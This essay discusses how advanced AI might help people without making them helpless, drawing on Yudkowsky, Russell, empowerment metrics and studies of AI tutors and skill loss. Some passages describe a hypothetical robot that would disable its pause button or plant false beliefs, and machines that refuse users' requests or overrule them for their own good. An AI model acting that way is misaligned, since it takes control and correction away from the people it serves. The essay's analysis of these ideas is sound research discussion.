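His example of the first danger is an AI whose goal is for a woman named Nadia to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 herself, so it gives her $250, and she ends up with $1,000,000. Another AI gives her $1,000,000 regardless of what she earns. She earns the same $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750.

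Suppose the predictions are always right, and let *e* be the amount Nadia earns. With the top-up, her total is the larger of *e* and $1,000,000. With the flat gift, it is *e* + $1,000,000.

| Nadia earns | Top-up she receives | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
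| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Under the top-up, if Nadia earns less than a million, an extra dollar of earnings makes her no richer because the AI gives her a dollar less. Under the flat gift, every extra dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. An outcome is counterfactually dependent on your choice if it would have been different had you chosen differently. Nadia's total always depends on her earnings in this way under the flat gift, but only above a million under the top-up. The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, yet Yudkowsky's example suggests that it interferes less with her life.

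Governments face a similar choice when they design benefits. If a state cuts support by a dollar for every dollar a claimant earns, she gains nothing by taking a small job. Participants in Altman's trial, by contrast, got $1,000 a month no matter how much they earned.

They still worked slightly less. The flat gift removes the first danger, but like a trust fund, it may leave the second, because a woman who already has a million dollars may not bother to earn another.

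### Who made Nadia's money?

*Free to Optimize* uses a dialogue to present two readings of the top-up. In the first, Nadia made 99.975% of the money and the AI contributed the remaining 0.025%. In the second, her effort to become a millionaire was an illusion, because the AI would have given her the whole million if she had done nothing.

Anyone who gives Nadia the credit can reply that the AI gave her $250 and left, and that if she had then stopped working, she would have had only $250. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how one thinks about predictions, so Yudkowsky brings in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice.

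In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take both nearly always find the closed box empty. Their reasoning is that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so they may as well have the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, because he treats his decision and the prediction of it as linked.

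The same disagreement applies to Nadia. If we hold the gift fixed at $250, her total is *e* + $250, and every dollar she earns adds to it. If we let the gift change with the prediction, her total is the larger of *e* and $1,000,000, and her earnings below a million don't change it. Someone who would take only the closed box has reason to prefer the second calculation, because if Nadia were going to stop working, the AI would have foreseen it and given her more.

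People who would take both boxes can accept much of this. If Nadia decides in January whether to work hard this year and the AI makes its prediction in February, her decision causally affects the gift, just as it would if the AI waited until December and topped up her earnings. The two camps disagree only about decisions she makes after the money arrives.

A reader objected that Nadia's future still depends a great deal on her, since she can work and receive very little from the AI, or not work and receive a fortune. This is true, because the AI has fixed only her wealth. A superintelligence that also fixed her health, career and marriage would leave her much less to decide.

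The dialogue then raises an awkward case, an AI whose goal is for Nadia to have exactly $1,999,750. It also predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her the same $1,000,000. Her work and her total are the same as under the flat gift, but this AI would have cancelled out any change in her earnings. On Yudkowsky's view she has steered her life less, although nothing she could see or feel is different. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked him whether two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said they could, because he used "fun" to mean what is worth having, and that it matters whether the person you love is real or a puppet.

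Yudkowsky admits it is a little scary to make the value of help depend on the details of an AI's reasoning. He thinks it is right in this case because it matters how people reach the outcome. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care how it was done or whether he or the AI did it.

One commenter simplified the requirement to what the AI would have done if Nadia had worked more or less, regardless of its reasoning. Another added that a bigger change in what she does should make a correspondingly bigger change in what she gets. Both suggestions seem like improvements because they replace a question about the AI's internals with one about its policy. But Nadia lives only one life, so she sees only one row of the table, and she would need to know the other rows to know that her choices affect what she gets.

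### Better rules, and nobody to ask

If rules are public and stable, people can learn them. Yudkowsky says that people pray to anything that resembles a god, and even when there isn't one. But nobody asks gravity to make an exception for their aeroplane. They know that gravity won't adapt to them, so they learn how it works and build wings. He therefore proposes a nicer world with rules that people can understand and use, and no meddling gods. He presents this as a minimum that any better idea should match.

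Yudkowsky got the idea partly from the law. Courts in many countries follow earlier decisions, a principle called stare decisis. He had assumed this was just respect for the past, which would be absurd in engineering. Then he learned the usual justification, that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict what a court will do. If a judge settled each dispute in whatever way seemed best at the time, the rulings might do some good in each case, but people couldn't rely on agreements such as leases.

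A commenter described another advantage of precedent. If a good person drives carelessly and hits a loathsome person who was driving well, the good person has to pay. Judges find this easier to accept if they know their decision will bind later courts, because they then have to think about the rule and not just who deserves sympathy.

The proposal would also keep some people from becoming unnecessary. If the machine answers nobody, the hospital pharmacist's patients can't turn to it instead of her. But rules can make people unnecessary too, since she will have no patients if one of the new rules is that nobody falls ill.

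In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 list of his positions, Yudkowsky imagines that the AI would set up the better rules, fade into the background, and finally vanish when people no longer needed it. An AI that has vanished can't dominate anyone, which would answer Sparrow's complaint about kind masters. But somebody might then build another superintelligence that granted requests, and its first users would soon gain a large advantage over everyone else. To prevent this, the original AI would have to stay and keep the power to interfere that Sparrow objects to.

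### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky thinks programmers should build into an AI a way of finding out what people want, rather than these rules themselves. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes one such method and starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but not what he wanted.

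Coherent Extrapolated Volition applies this idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to push humanity towards a specific outcome.

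Yudkowsky guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would favour a small set of background rules over an AI that arranged the details of individual lives. The rules would resemble laws of nature more than regulations, and people could learn them all in a reasonable time. His example of an existing rule, which he would like to reverse, is that people grow weaker and sicker with age and then die.

Yudkowsky left the rules out of the original program because they are complicated, are only guesses, and would be hard to remove later, and because people might prefer to live some other way. The stable-rules world is therefore his prediction of what humanity would choose. If humanity wanted an AI that answered requests instead, the method is supposed to produce one. He was not firmly attached to the method either, and declared part of the essay obsolete within two days of writing it.

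The example of Fred may not reassure someone who worries about paternalism. Handing him box B is harmless because he would agree at once if he could look inside. But extrapolation can also reach wishes that people would accept only after years of education, or could not understand at all. Yudkowsky says a human helper should stop if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too fond of meddling in others' lives "for their own good". He thinks an AI needs different precautions, such as giving distant, barely comprehensible wishes more power to forbid than to command. The humanoids, his example of what to avoid, also mostly forbade things.

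### Could anyone understand the rules?

Unlike gravity, a rule that nobody is crippled by a moment's carelessness depends on what people care about, which makes it harder to use. Something has to decide whether a motorcyclist who rode for an hour without a helmet was careless for a moment, and whether a boxer's injury was an accident. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* argued that the improved rules we want would be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence, so we might end up living under an alien mind that merely looked like a law of nature. He thought it might be better for the machine to seem like a person, since people are good at predicting one another.

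Yudkowsky answered that only the rules have to be comprehensible, and the process that produces them can be arbitrarily complicated. A judge's brain is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but most people find a judge easier to predict, because they can ask themselves what they would decide in the judge's place.

This is a reasonable answer, though it weakens the comparison with gravity. If the machine has to judge carelessness as a person would, it has to look closely at individual lives, and would be more like an incorruptible magistrate who ignores all pleas.

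Human law is a discouraging precedent. Yudkowsky says that modern legal systems do badly by his standard because no one can know all the regulations. He suggested a constitutional rule that one person must be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Another reader doubted that this was possible, since laws need complicated language to avoid ambiguity. When someone else claimed that a good tax code would take about a page, others asked how he would define income. A superintelligence might write better laws than a legislature, but if simplicity and exactness conflict, it would still have to trade some of one for the other.

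### Emergencies

Suppose a girl is trapped in a flooding cave, and no rule covers caves. If the machine rescues her, the next person in trouble will expect the same, and people will go back to praying for help. If it doesn't, she drowns even though the machine could easily have saved her.

The machine could have had a rule for this from the start, such as that anyone who runs out of air underground wakes up safely on the surface. The rule would apply equally to everyone, and cavers could plan around it, but they would also take more risks and have less at stake. No short list of rules could cover every emergency, so eventually another girl would be in a situation nobody had thought of. Making the rules clear also wouldn't settle whether a machine may withhold a rescue or a cure for the sake of people's agency.

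*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* allows for larger emergencies. Yudkowsky expected people to want the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid", but not to do humanity's work or decide its future. It could stop a plague or an asteroid and then stop intervening. He also wanted a way out if the arrangement was a mistake: "If we scream, the rules change".

Yudkowsky meant that humanity as a whole could change the rules when people scream, much as citizens can amend a constitution. That makes the rules less stable than gravity, but a single drowning girl still could not change them, so their stability would not help her.

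A machine that listens to nobody would also be hard to correct. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* predicts that developers of the first artificial general intelligences, or AGIs, will make them follow instructions. Developers then don't have to specify human values precisely, and the machine can help people keep it working as intended. Yudkowsky's proposal rules out a machine that keeps following people's instructions. People could tell an instruction-following AGI to set up better rules and then stop taking instructions, but once it obeyed, they could no longer fix its mistakes.

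### Who chooses the rules?

Whoever starts the process makes a large choice on everyone's behalf. The economist Robin Hanson pressed this point in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*. He argued that wanting an AI to follow everyone's considered wishes instead of Yudkowsky's own was still Yudkowsky's preference, and that many people would see his attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to divide a pie into equal shares is not equivalent to someone who grabs all of it. The comparison is partly fair, but it leaves out that people usually have a say in whether their pie is divided. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of Hanson's point in 2004, when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

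The machine's own influence may be a bigger problem. A superintelligence might predict how every life would go under each possible set of rules, then pick the set that produced the lives it wanted. People would seem free under stable laws, but the machine would have chosen the results in advance, like the AI that wanted Nadia to have exactly $1,999,750.

By choosing the rules, the machine could also decide many individual outcomes. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 100 rules and the machine can set each in 1,000 ways, which gives 10³⁰⁰ possible worlds. If each yes-or-no outcome it insists on, such as whether Nadia becomes a doctor, rules out half of the remaining worlds, then only one world is left after about 1,000 such demands. Yudkowsky counts influence in the same way when he says that allowing programmers three attempts would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since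 choosing among three options is equivalent to answering about 1.6 yes-or-no questions.

Even if the machine writing the rules could predict perfectly, a short list of universal rules would let it choose only a thousand outcomes among eight billion people, which would leave most lives alone. It could still use those choices on matters that affect everyone, such as whether there is a world war, and many people would want it to. Having few rules that are the same for everybody makes them easy to learn, and the limit on the machine's choices is another good reason to insist on it.

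### People who would rather have help

In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a reply to Yudkowsky's laws, Alicorn (2012) wrote that different people might do best under different laws, and that she would like a predictable future. She didn't want to have to wait centuries to play the flute while she learned to whittle one. If an AI could get her out of trouble but left her in it to give her something to do, she would resent that as she had resented busywork at school.

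Her most serious objection is that if people know an AI set the rules, whatever they can't have will be "somebody's fault", whereas nobody is responsible for gravity. Yudkowsky's comparison with nature is weakest here. A climber who breaks her leg today may blame bad luck, but in the improved world she would know that a machine had considered broken legs and decided to allow them.

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, replied that Yudkowsky's laws were meant to help readers notice flaws in proposed utopias, never for an AI to enforce. He said programmers should instead give an AI a method for working out the rules. His reply answers the charge that Yudkowsky wanted to impose his own tastes, but not the complaint about blame, because somebody would still have built the method.

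Another reader suggested tailoring the rules to each person without letting people choose them, so that someone who only wanted to play the flute would start with a flute. Alicorn might be happier in such a world, but the machine would then be setting separate rules for eight billion people, and could use them to control far more than a thousand outcomes. She would also find it difficult to tell a rule made for her alone from a god's meddling.

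A commenter on *Free to Optimize* wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that an AI had dreamed up. He feared he would lose all motivation if he knew the rules had been made easier for him. But he also wanted to be able to drop out now and then and rest somewhere easier, because people can despair. These wishes are in tension, since a place to rest would itself make life easier.

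## Russell's proposal: a machine that sometimes refuses to help

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, would rather build a machine that tries to do what people want than one that answers nobody, like Yudkowsky's. His machine would sometimes refuse to help, because he thinks people don't want to become helpless. He calls the danger enfeeblement, in which people hand over so much to machines that they lose their skills, their independence and any reason to learn.

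### A trillion years of learning

In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 interview about his book *Human Compatible*, Russell says that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. He thinks they did it because they had to. When the engineers who understand a city's power supply retire, younger people must already have learned how it works, or the city loses power. Schools and academies reward learning with grades and Nobel prizes, but Russell expects such customs to decay quickly once nobody needs competent people, unless we act to prevent it.

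Russell's example is E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and nobody has a useful job. The most useful thing people can think of to do is listen to one another's lectures over a network. When the machine breaks down, they can't live without it. Russell thinks their life before the breakdown was already a disaster, and he lists it with nuclear war and climate change. He told CNN in 2023 that losing "the incentive to learn and to be capable of anything" would be another form of catastrophe.

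The evidence for this is thin. Russell mentions children raised by wolves, who don't speak, write poems or wonder about physics, and infers that scientific curiosity comes from culture, not nature. But those children also grew up without language or human affection, so we can learn little from them about well-loved children who never have to pass an exam. Darwin is a better test, since nothing forced him to study barnacles, but he grew up in a society that needed and admired competent people. Russell's worry is about people born long after that need has gone, whom nobody has been able to observe.

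Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell, warns in his summary of the book of a further danger, that children who never expect to need a job may not learn enough to work out what they want machines to do. This would be a problem even if incompetence were not bad in itself, because people who don't know what they want can't direct a machine or notice when it has misunderstood them.

Russell has not become more hopeful since. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth's December 2025 interview for The Times, quotes him asking why people would get out of bed or go to school if a safe superintelligence had ended disease and drudgery. He keeps asking people to describe a healthy life beside such a machine, and "No one is able to do it", though he doesn't say that such a life is impossible. Banks and Bostrom have both tried, so he presumably means that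 no description has convinced him. The lack of a convincing description, like Alexander's doubt that he could write a story set in a solved world, is only weak evidence that no such life could exist.

### The assistance game

*Human Compatible* proposes three principles for designing AI:

- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.
- It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
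- Its ultimate source of information about them is how people behave.

Russell says the first principle already protects autonomy, because people don't want to be enfeebled in the long run. A machine that served all their preferences would sometimes tell them to tie their own shoelaces, as parents eventually tell a child.

The three principles describe what Russell calls an assistance game. A person and a machine both do well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Only she knows what that is, and she may not know it very clearly, so the machine has to work it out by watching her. Russell points out that people infer what others want from their behaviour all the time. If you see a man take money from a cash machine, you assume he wanted cash. If he then steps back and does it again, you may start to wonder, until you notice the camera crew and realise he is an actor.

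The machine therefore treats a request as evidence of what someone wants, not as an order. Alexander's review of *Human Compatible*, on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a man who asks for paperclips. The machine starts to turn his dog into paperclips, and he lunges for the off switch. A machine with the fixed goal of making paperclips would have a reason to stop him. Russell's machine would take the lunge as a sign that it had misunderstood him, and let him switch it off. In his 2024 talk *AI*, Russell adds that machines playing this game would leave each part of the world alone unless they were sure people wanted it changed. He reported good results from an assistant in the video game Minecraft that works out what a player is building and helps, but said such systems were far from ready to replace chatbots.

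### Help now, or independence later

Suppose Ruth owns a bakery and asks the machine to do her accounts every Friday. She may just want them done, or she may want to be able to do them herself one day but is always too tired by Friday evening. Her requests show what she wants that week, but not whether she wants to be independent over the next twenty years.

As a rough example, suppose the machine initially considers both explanations equally likely. If Ruth doesn't care about learning, she will ask for help every Friday. If she would like to learn, she will ask on nine Fridays out of ten and try to do the accounts herself on the other. After ten requests in a row, the machine should be 74% confident that she doesn't care, and after twenty, 89%. But about a third of the people who wanted to learn would also ask on ten Fridays in a row, and one in eight would ask on twenty, so the machine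 could reason correctly and still let many of them down.

The machine may do even worse if it never considers the right explanation. Russell gives the example of a robot trying to learn how much a woman values paperclips. To her, they are worth 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considers that the day might matter, it can't discover this, however long it watches her. Similarly, a machine that only tried to work out what Ruth wanted each Friday could watch her for years and never learn that she wanted to run her business unaided. But if it treated every time of day and every room in her house as possibly relevant, it wouldn't learn anything general about her. Russell wrote in 2019 that no working system solves this problem.

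The machine could look for other evidence, such as a half-finished bookkeeping course, or ask Ruth when she is rested. Russell also expects machines to learn from books what people generally want, then adjust to each person they get to know. A machine that refused to do Ruth's accounts might therefore be relying mostly on a belief about people in general, and that belief is wrong about some of them. Alicorn, for example, would rather play the flute than learn to whittle one, so by Russell's principles the machine should give her a flute.

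If Ruth insists, the machine has to decide whether her insistence is better evidence of what she wants or another lapse. She can overrule it by switching it off, but then she loses its help with everything else. A sensible machine might take her reaching for the switch as proof that it was wrong and do the accounts, in which case it would refuse only until she lost patience. If it instead treated her anger as a symptom of tiredness, it would be hard to say that she was in charge.

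Wiblin told Russell that the shoelace example seemed somewhat patronising. Russell agreed that a parent and child are the wrong model, because people are supposed to be in charge of the machines, which makes us more like parents whose children treat them as children. He said that neither nature nor human society offers a better comparison, so we will have to work out the relationship from scratch. His answer is candid, but it leaves open whose decision should stand when Ruth and the machine disagree.

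The machine's choice is even harder if Ruth changes. After twenty years without opening a ledger, she may sincerely no longer want to. The machine would then be serving a preference that its own help had produced. Russell has called changes in preferences one of the major philosophical problems for his approach, and he wants to rule out machines that satisfy people by manipulating them. That rule wouldn't cover Ruth's case, because the machine only did what she asked and she got used to it. The machine could give weight to what she wanted at 30, but it would then be overruling her at 50. Otherwise, nothing has gone wrong by its own standards, and the same would be true of a whole population that had come to like its lectures.

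### Measuring what people can bring about

Some researchers would reward an AI for increasing people's power to bring about different outcomes, rather than have it guess what they want. One measure of this power is called empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 using channel capacity from communication theory, which is the most information a channel such as a telephone line can reliably carry. They treated a person's action as the message sent and the resulting state of the world as the message received.

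In symbols, if *A* is the action and *S* is the state that follows, empowerment is the largest possible value of

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

where *H*(*S*) is how uncertain an observer would be about the outcome before seeing the action, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is how uncertain they would still be afterwards. "Largest possible" means that we try every way of mixing the available actions and keep the best. If each action leads for certain to its own outcome, nothing is uncertain once the action is known, and *n* outcomes give log₂ *n* bits.

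Suppose a woman leaves work in a driverless car with four buttons, each of which takes her somewhere different. A helper can then change what the buttons do.

| What the buttons do | Her empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four buttons lead to four places | 2 bits |
| Every button leads to the place she would like best | 0 bits |
| The helper adds four buttons that lead to four new places | 3 bits |
| Only two buttons work, and each takes her to the other one's destination 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |

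The second row quantifies the complaint about Nadia's top-up. The woman may have a lovely evening at the lake, but her choice of button made no difference. An AI that tried to maximise her empowerment would never arrange this, but one that only tried to please her might.

However, the third row would still be 3 bits if all four new places were rubbish dumps, because the measure counts outcomes whether or not anybody wants them. It also depends on which outcomes count as different. Eight parking spaces outside the same supermarket could count as 3 bits, just as eight towns do. And more choice doesn't help someone who has already made up her mind, such as a woman with appendicitis who wants the car to go to the hospital whichever button she presses.

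A measure that looks far enough ahead would at least favour the hospital, because someone who dies this evening has no choices tomorrow.

### An assistant that stops at the decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants. These assistants often suggest a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it and then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when there was a real decision to make.

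Empowerment is hard to calculate for anything as complicated as code, so the researchers used predictability as a stand-in. If a language model can easily guess what a programmer will type next, typing it gives her little influence over how the program turns out. They took finished programs, cut each off at a random point, and had a model estimate how likely the remaining text was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation that stayed above a set probability. With the threshold they used for human volunteers, about 6%, the assistant could write 26 pieces of code in a row if each was 90% predictable. It would stop much sooner if the program could plausibly go several ways.

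When another AI played the programmer, the new assistant on average nearly tripled the share of problems solved, compared with assistants trained more conventionally. The researchers then asked 18 people to try it alongside an untrained assistant with a cap on the length of its suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the new one more, which would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time if people had no preference. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be luck.

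Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the old one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the new one. The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so each participant accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the old one's. Participants preferred the new assistant even though they used its help less often, which suggests that people may like an assistant that holds back. But its suggestions were also about half as long, and participants may have just found it less annoying.

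All the problems came from programming competitions, and Ellis and colleagues call their estimate of predictability rough. They also didn't test whether participants could program better or worse afterwards, which researchers have studied with pupils and chatbots. An experienced programmer loses little when a machine types the routine lines, but a beginner may need to type them many times before she understands them.

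### A robot that wants people to have power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) make a more ambitious proposal, covering whole populations, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their robot considers many goals a person might have, without trying to guess her actual ones. It estimates how likely she would be to achieve each goal if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and other people's actions. To calculate her power, it raises each probability to an exponent greater than 1, adds the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. They suggest an exponent of 2, which gives more weight to goals she can achieve reliably.

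In the driverless car, four dependable buttons still give 2 bits, and a car that always goes to the lake still gives 0. But if the car picks one of the four places at random whatever she presses, each probability is a quarter, their squares add up to a quarter, and her power is −2 bits. By this measure, a helper that ignores her leaves her with less power if it acts at random than if it follows a fixed plan.

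The robot also tries to spread power among people. Someone who can reliably choose among *n* goals adds −1/*n* to the total, so an extra option raises the total most when it goes to someone who has few. If two people have two options each, the total is −1. If the robot takes one option from the first person and gives the second a million, the total falls slightly below −1, so it won't do this. Heitzig and Potham say that this discourages the robot from taking away anyone's last choice between two things. But the robot would still have a reason to take that choice if doing so gave a million options each to two other people who had started with two, because the total would rise from −1.5 to about −1.

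Underhill would like some of what they predict. An AI that maximised plain empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but theirs takes into account that people get confused. With squared probabilities, it would offer about 6 options to someone fairly bad at picking what suits her, and about 19 to someone better at it. It would hand over something dangerous only if it expected the person to come to little harm, so Aurora would probably get her needles back. If people made mistakes 10% of the time, it would ask them to confirm a command twice and then obey.

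Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated world, where a locked door separated a person from part of a grid. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the world was very small and had only one simulated person, and they call for independent critics to look for faults in the whole approach.

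Heitzig and Potham themselves found several faults. The robot might carry out research that only it could understand, and end up more powerful than the people it served. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals, for example by convincing everyone in a town during a drought that their neighbours were saving water. It would usually leave its pause button working, but might disable it if it thought that people would lose a lot of power without its help, whereas Russell's machine is supposed to accept being switched off. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when they increased people's total power. One could defend the deliberate errors of Asimov's Machines in much the same way.

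*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out a closely related measure of everyone's long-term power, which combines each person's ability to reach each goal. The robot again needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal. If that model overestimated people's abilities, the robot would count power that they couldn't use.

None of this prevents enfeeblement. A man whose robot will do any of eight things he asks has 3 bits of power, even if he can do almost nothing for himself. Forster's characters might have had a lot of power by this measure until the machine broke down.

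As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might one day start acting at random, or even against people's power. Suppose the man could achieve four things without the robot if he had learned some skills, and only one if he hadn't. If the robot is sure that it will always work, teaching him adds nothing, because he has 3 bits either way. If it assumes a 10% chance of failing, he has 2.9 bits on average with the skills and 2.7 without them, so it has a reason to teach him.

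But the robot would be teaching him only in case it broke down. The more reliable it became, the less reason it would have to teach him, unless its makers forced it to keep overestimating its chance of failure. Russell wanted people to keep their skills even if the machine never broke down.

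## Tutors and chatbots that hold back answers

Some teaching software is already designed not to do pupils' work for them, so that they can manage alone later. It is far less capable than the machine Russell has in mind, but researchers can test whether holding back help in this way benefits pupils. One experiment comes close to testing the case of the father who did his daughter's maths homework every evening.

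### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost describes a randomised trial in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's maths. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutor that used the same model but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

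During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. The researchers then tested everyone without AI. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, but this harm was largely absent in the tutor group. If the textbook group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 both times, the chatbot group would have scored 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the tutor group would have scored 68 and then close to 30.

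Holding back answers therefore seems to have prevented a loss, but pupils ended up no better at maths than with a textbook. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a tutor for university students, warns against mistaking this result for a gain. The maths tutor also had the teachers' input, which may have helped prevent the loss. A fairer test would give the chatbot the same material and let it answer freely.

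A parent who saw only the practice marks would have been delighted with both machines.

### Skill after the help stops

Adults who are learning something new can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with programmers. InfoQ (2026) reports that 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks using a programming library that none of them knew, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz to test their understanding. Anthropic, which published the research, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that may have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI's code.

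The engineers who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more motivated.

Two other studies have the same weakness. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse at the end. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers between 2018 and 2025, without assigning anyone to use or avoid AI. Most of those whose records suggested that AI was doing their practice for them improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among people who had qualified for two leading international contests, perhaps because those contests select people who use AI to practise more.

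AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly decided which undergraduates could use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Students who had AI did better on a test taken without it right afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who let it write for them. The AI was off-the-shelf, so any restraint came from the students.

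The type of task may explain why ordinary AI harmed the Turkish pupils and helped these undergraduates. A pupil who copies the answer to an equation skips the work she would have learned from. The undergraduates with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up.

Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it, and the best evidence of such loss comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, where software can now point out suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced the software, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months afterwards.

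In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no clear decline in detection among doctors in Norway after they stopped using AI software. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software. The less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the last figure was hardly better than the first. Experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% afterwards.

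The Norwegian and Polish results may not conflict. At the pessimistic end of the Norwegian uncertainty range, experienced doctors' detection rate would have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. Neither study was randomised, and both compared earlier examinations with later ones, so a change in the patients could have hidden a loss of skill or looked like one.

Holding back answers, as a tutor does, would not suit these doctors, because software that did not flag a growth in order to keep them alert would put the patient at risk. They would have to practise on recordings instead.

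### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should consider people's long-term interests as well as their immediate wishes. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just write it. But if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should help her do that. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support but also encourage them to have other sources.

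The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to support people's ties to others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. In an example from the first version, from 2024, a company sets up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the company's instructions outrank the pupil's.

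Outside such products, restraint is usually optional. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google and Anthropic have similar features. The model asks questions and gives hints, but the user can switch the mode off whenever she likes. This makes it a weak form of self-binding, which means arranging in advance for someone to refuse you something later, even if you then ask for it.

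The test of reflection is what a person would think of her reliance if she were calm and understood its effects. A man who has AI translate his Polish landlord's letters would probably be content never to read the originals himself. A student who has moved to Warsaw to learn Polish might regret asking for the same translations. Their requests could be identical, so an AI couldn't tell the two apart from the wording alone. Russell's machine had the same difficulty with Ruth's accounts.

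### How assistants score

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well assistants support human agency. They chose six kinds of behaviour and had an AI model write 500 messages from imaginary users for each. Another model marked the replies of 25 assistants, starting each reply at ten points and deducting points for each fault.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
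|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, who has asked the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a user who has asked not to be told the answer | 33.5% |
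| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser, for example | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for a crucial fact that the user left out | 24.2% |

The learning scores are the most surprising. In one test, a statistics student asks the assistant to walk her through a problem without directly explaining it. Giving only hints would not be paternalistic here, because she asked for them, but assistants typically explained everything and then stated the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest learning score, at 62%, and GPT-5, the best of OpenAI's models, scored 43%.

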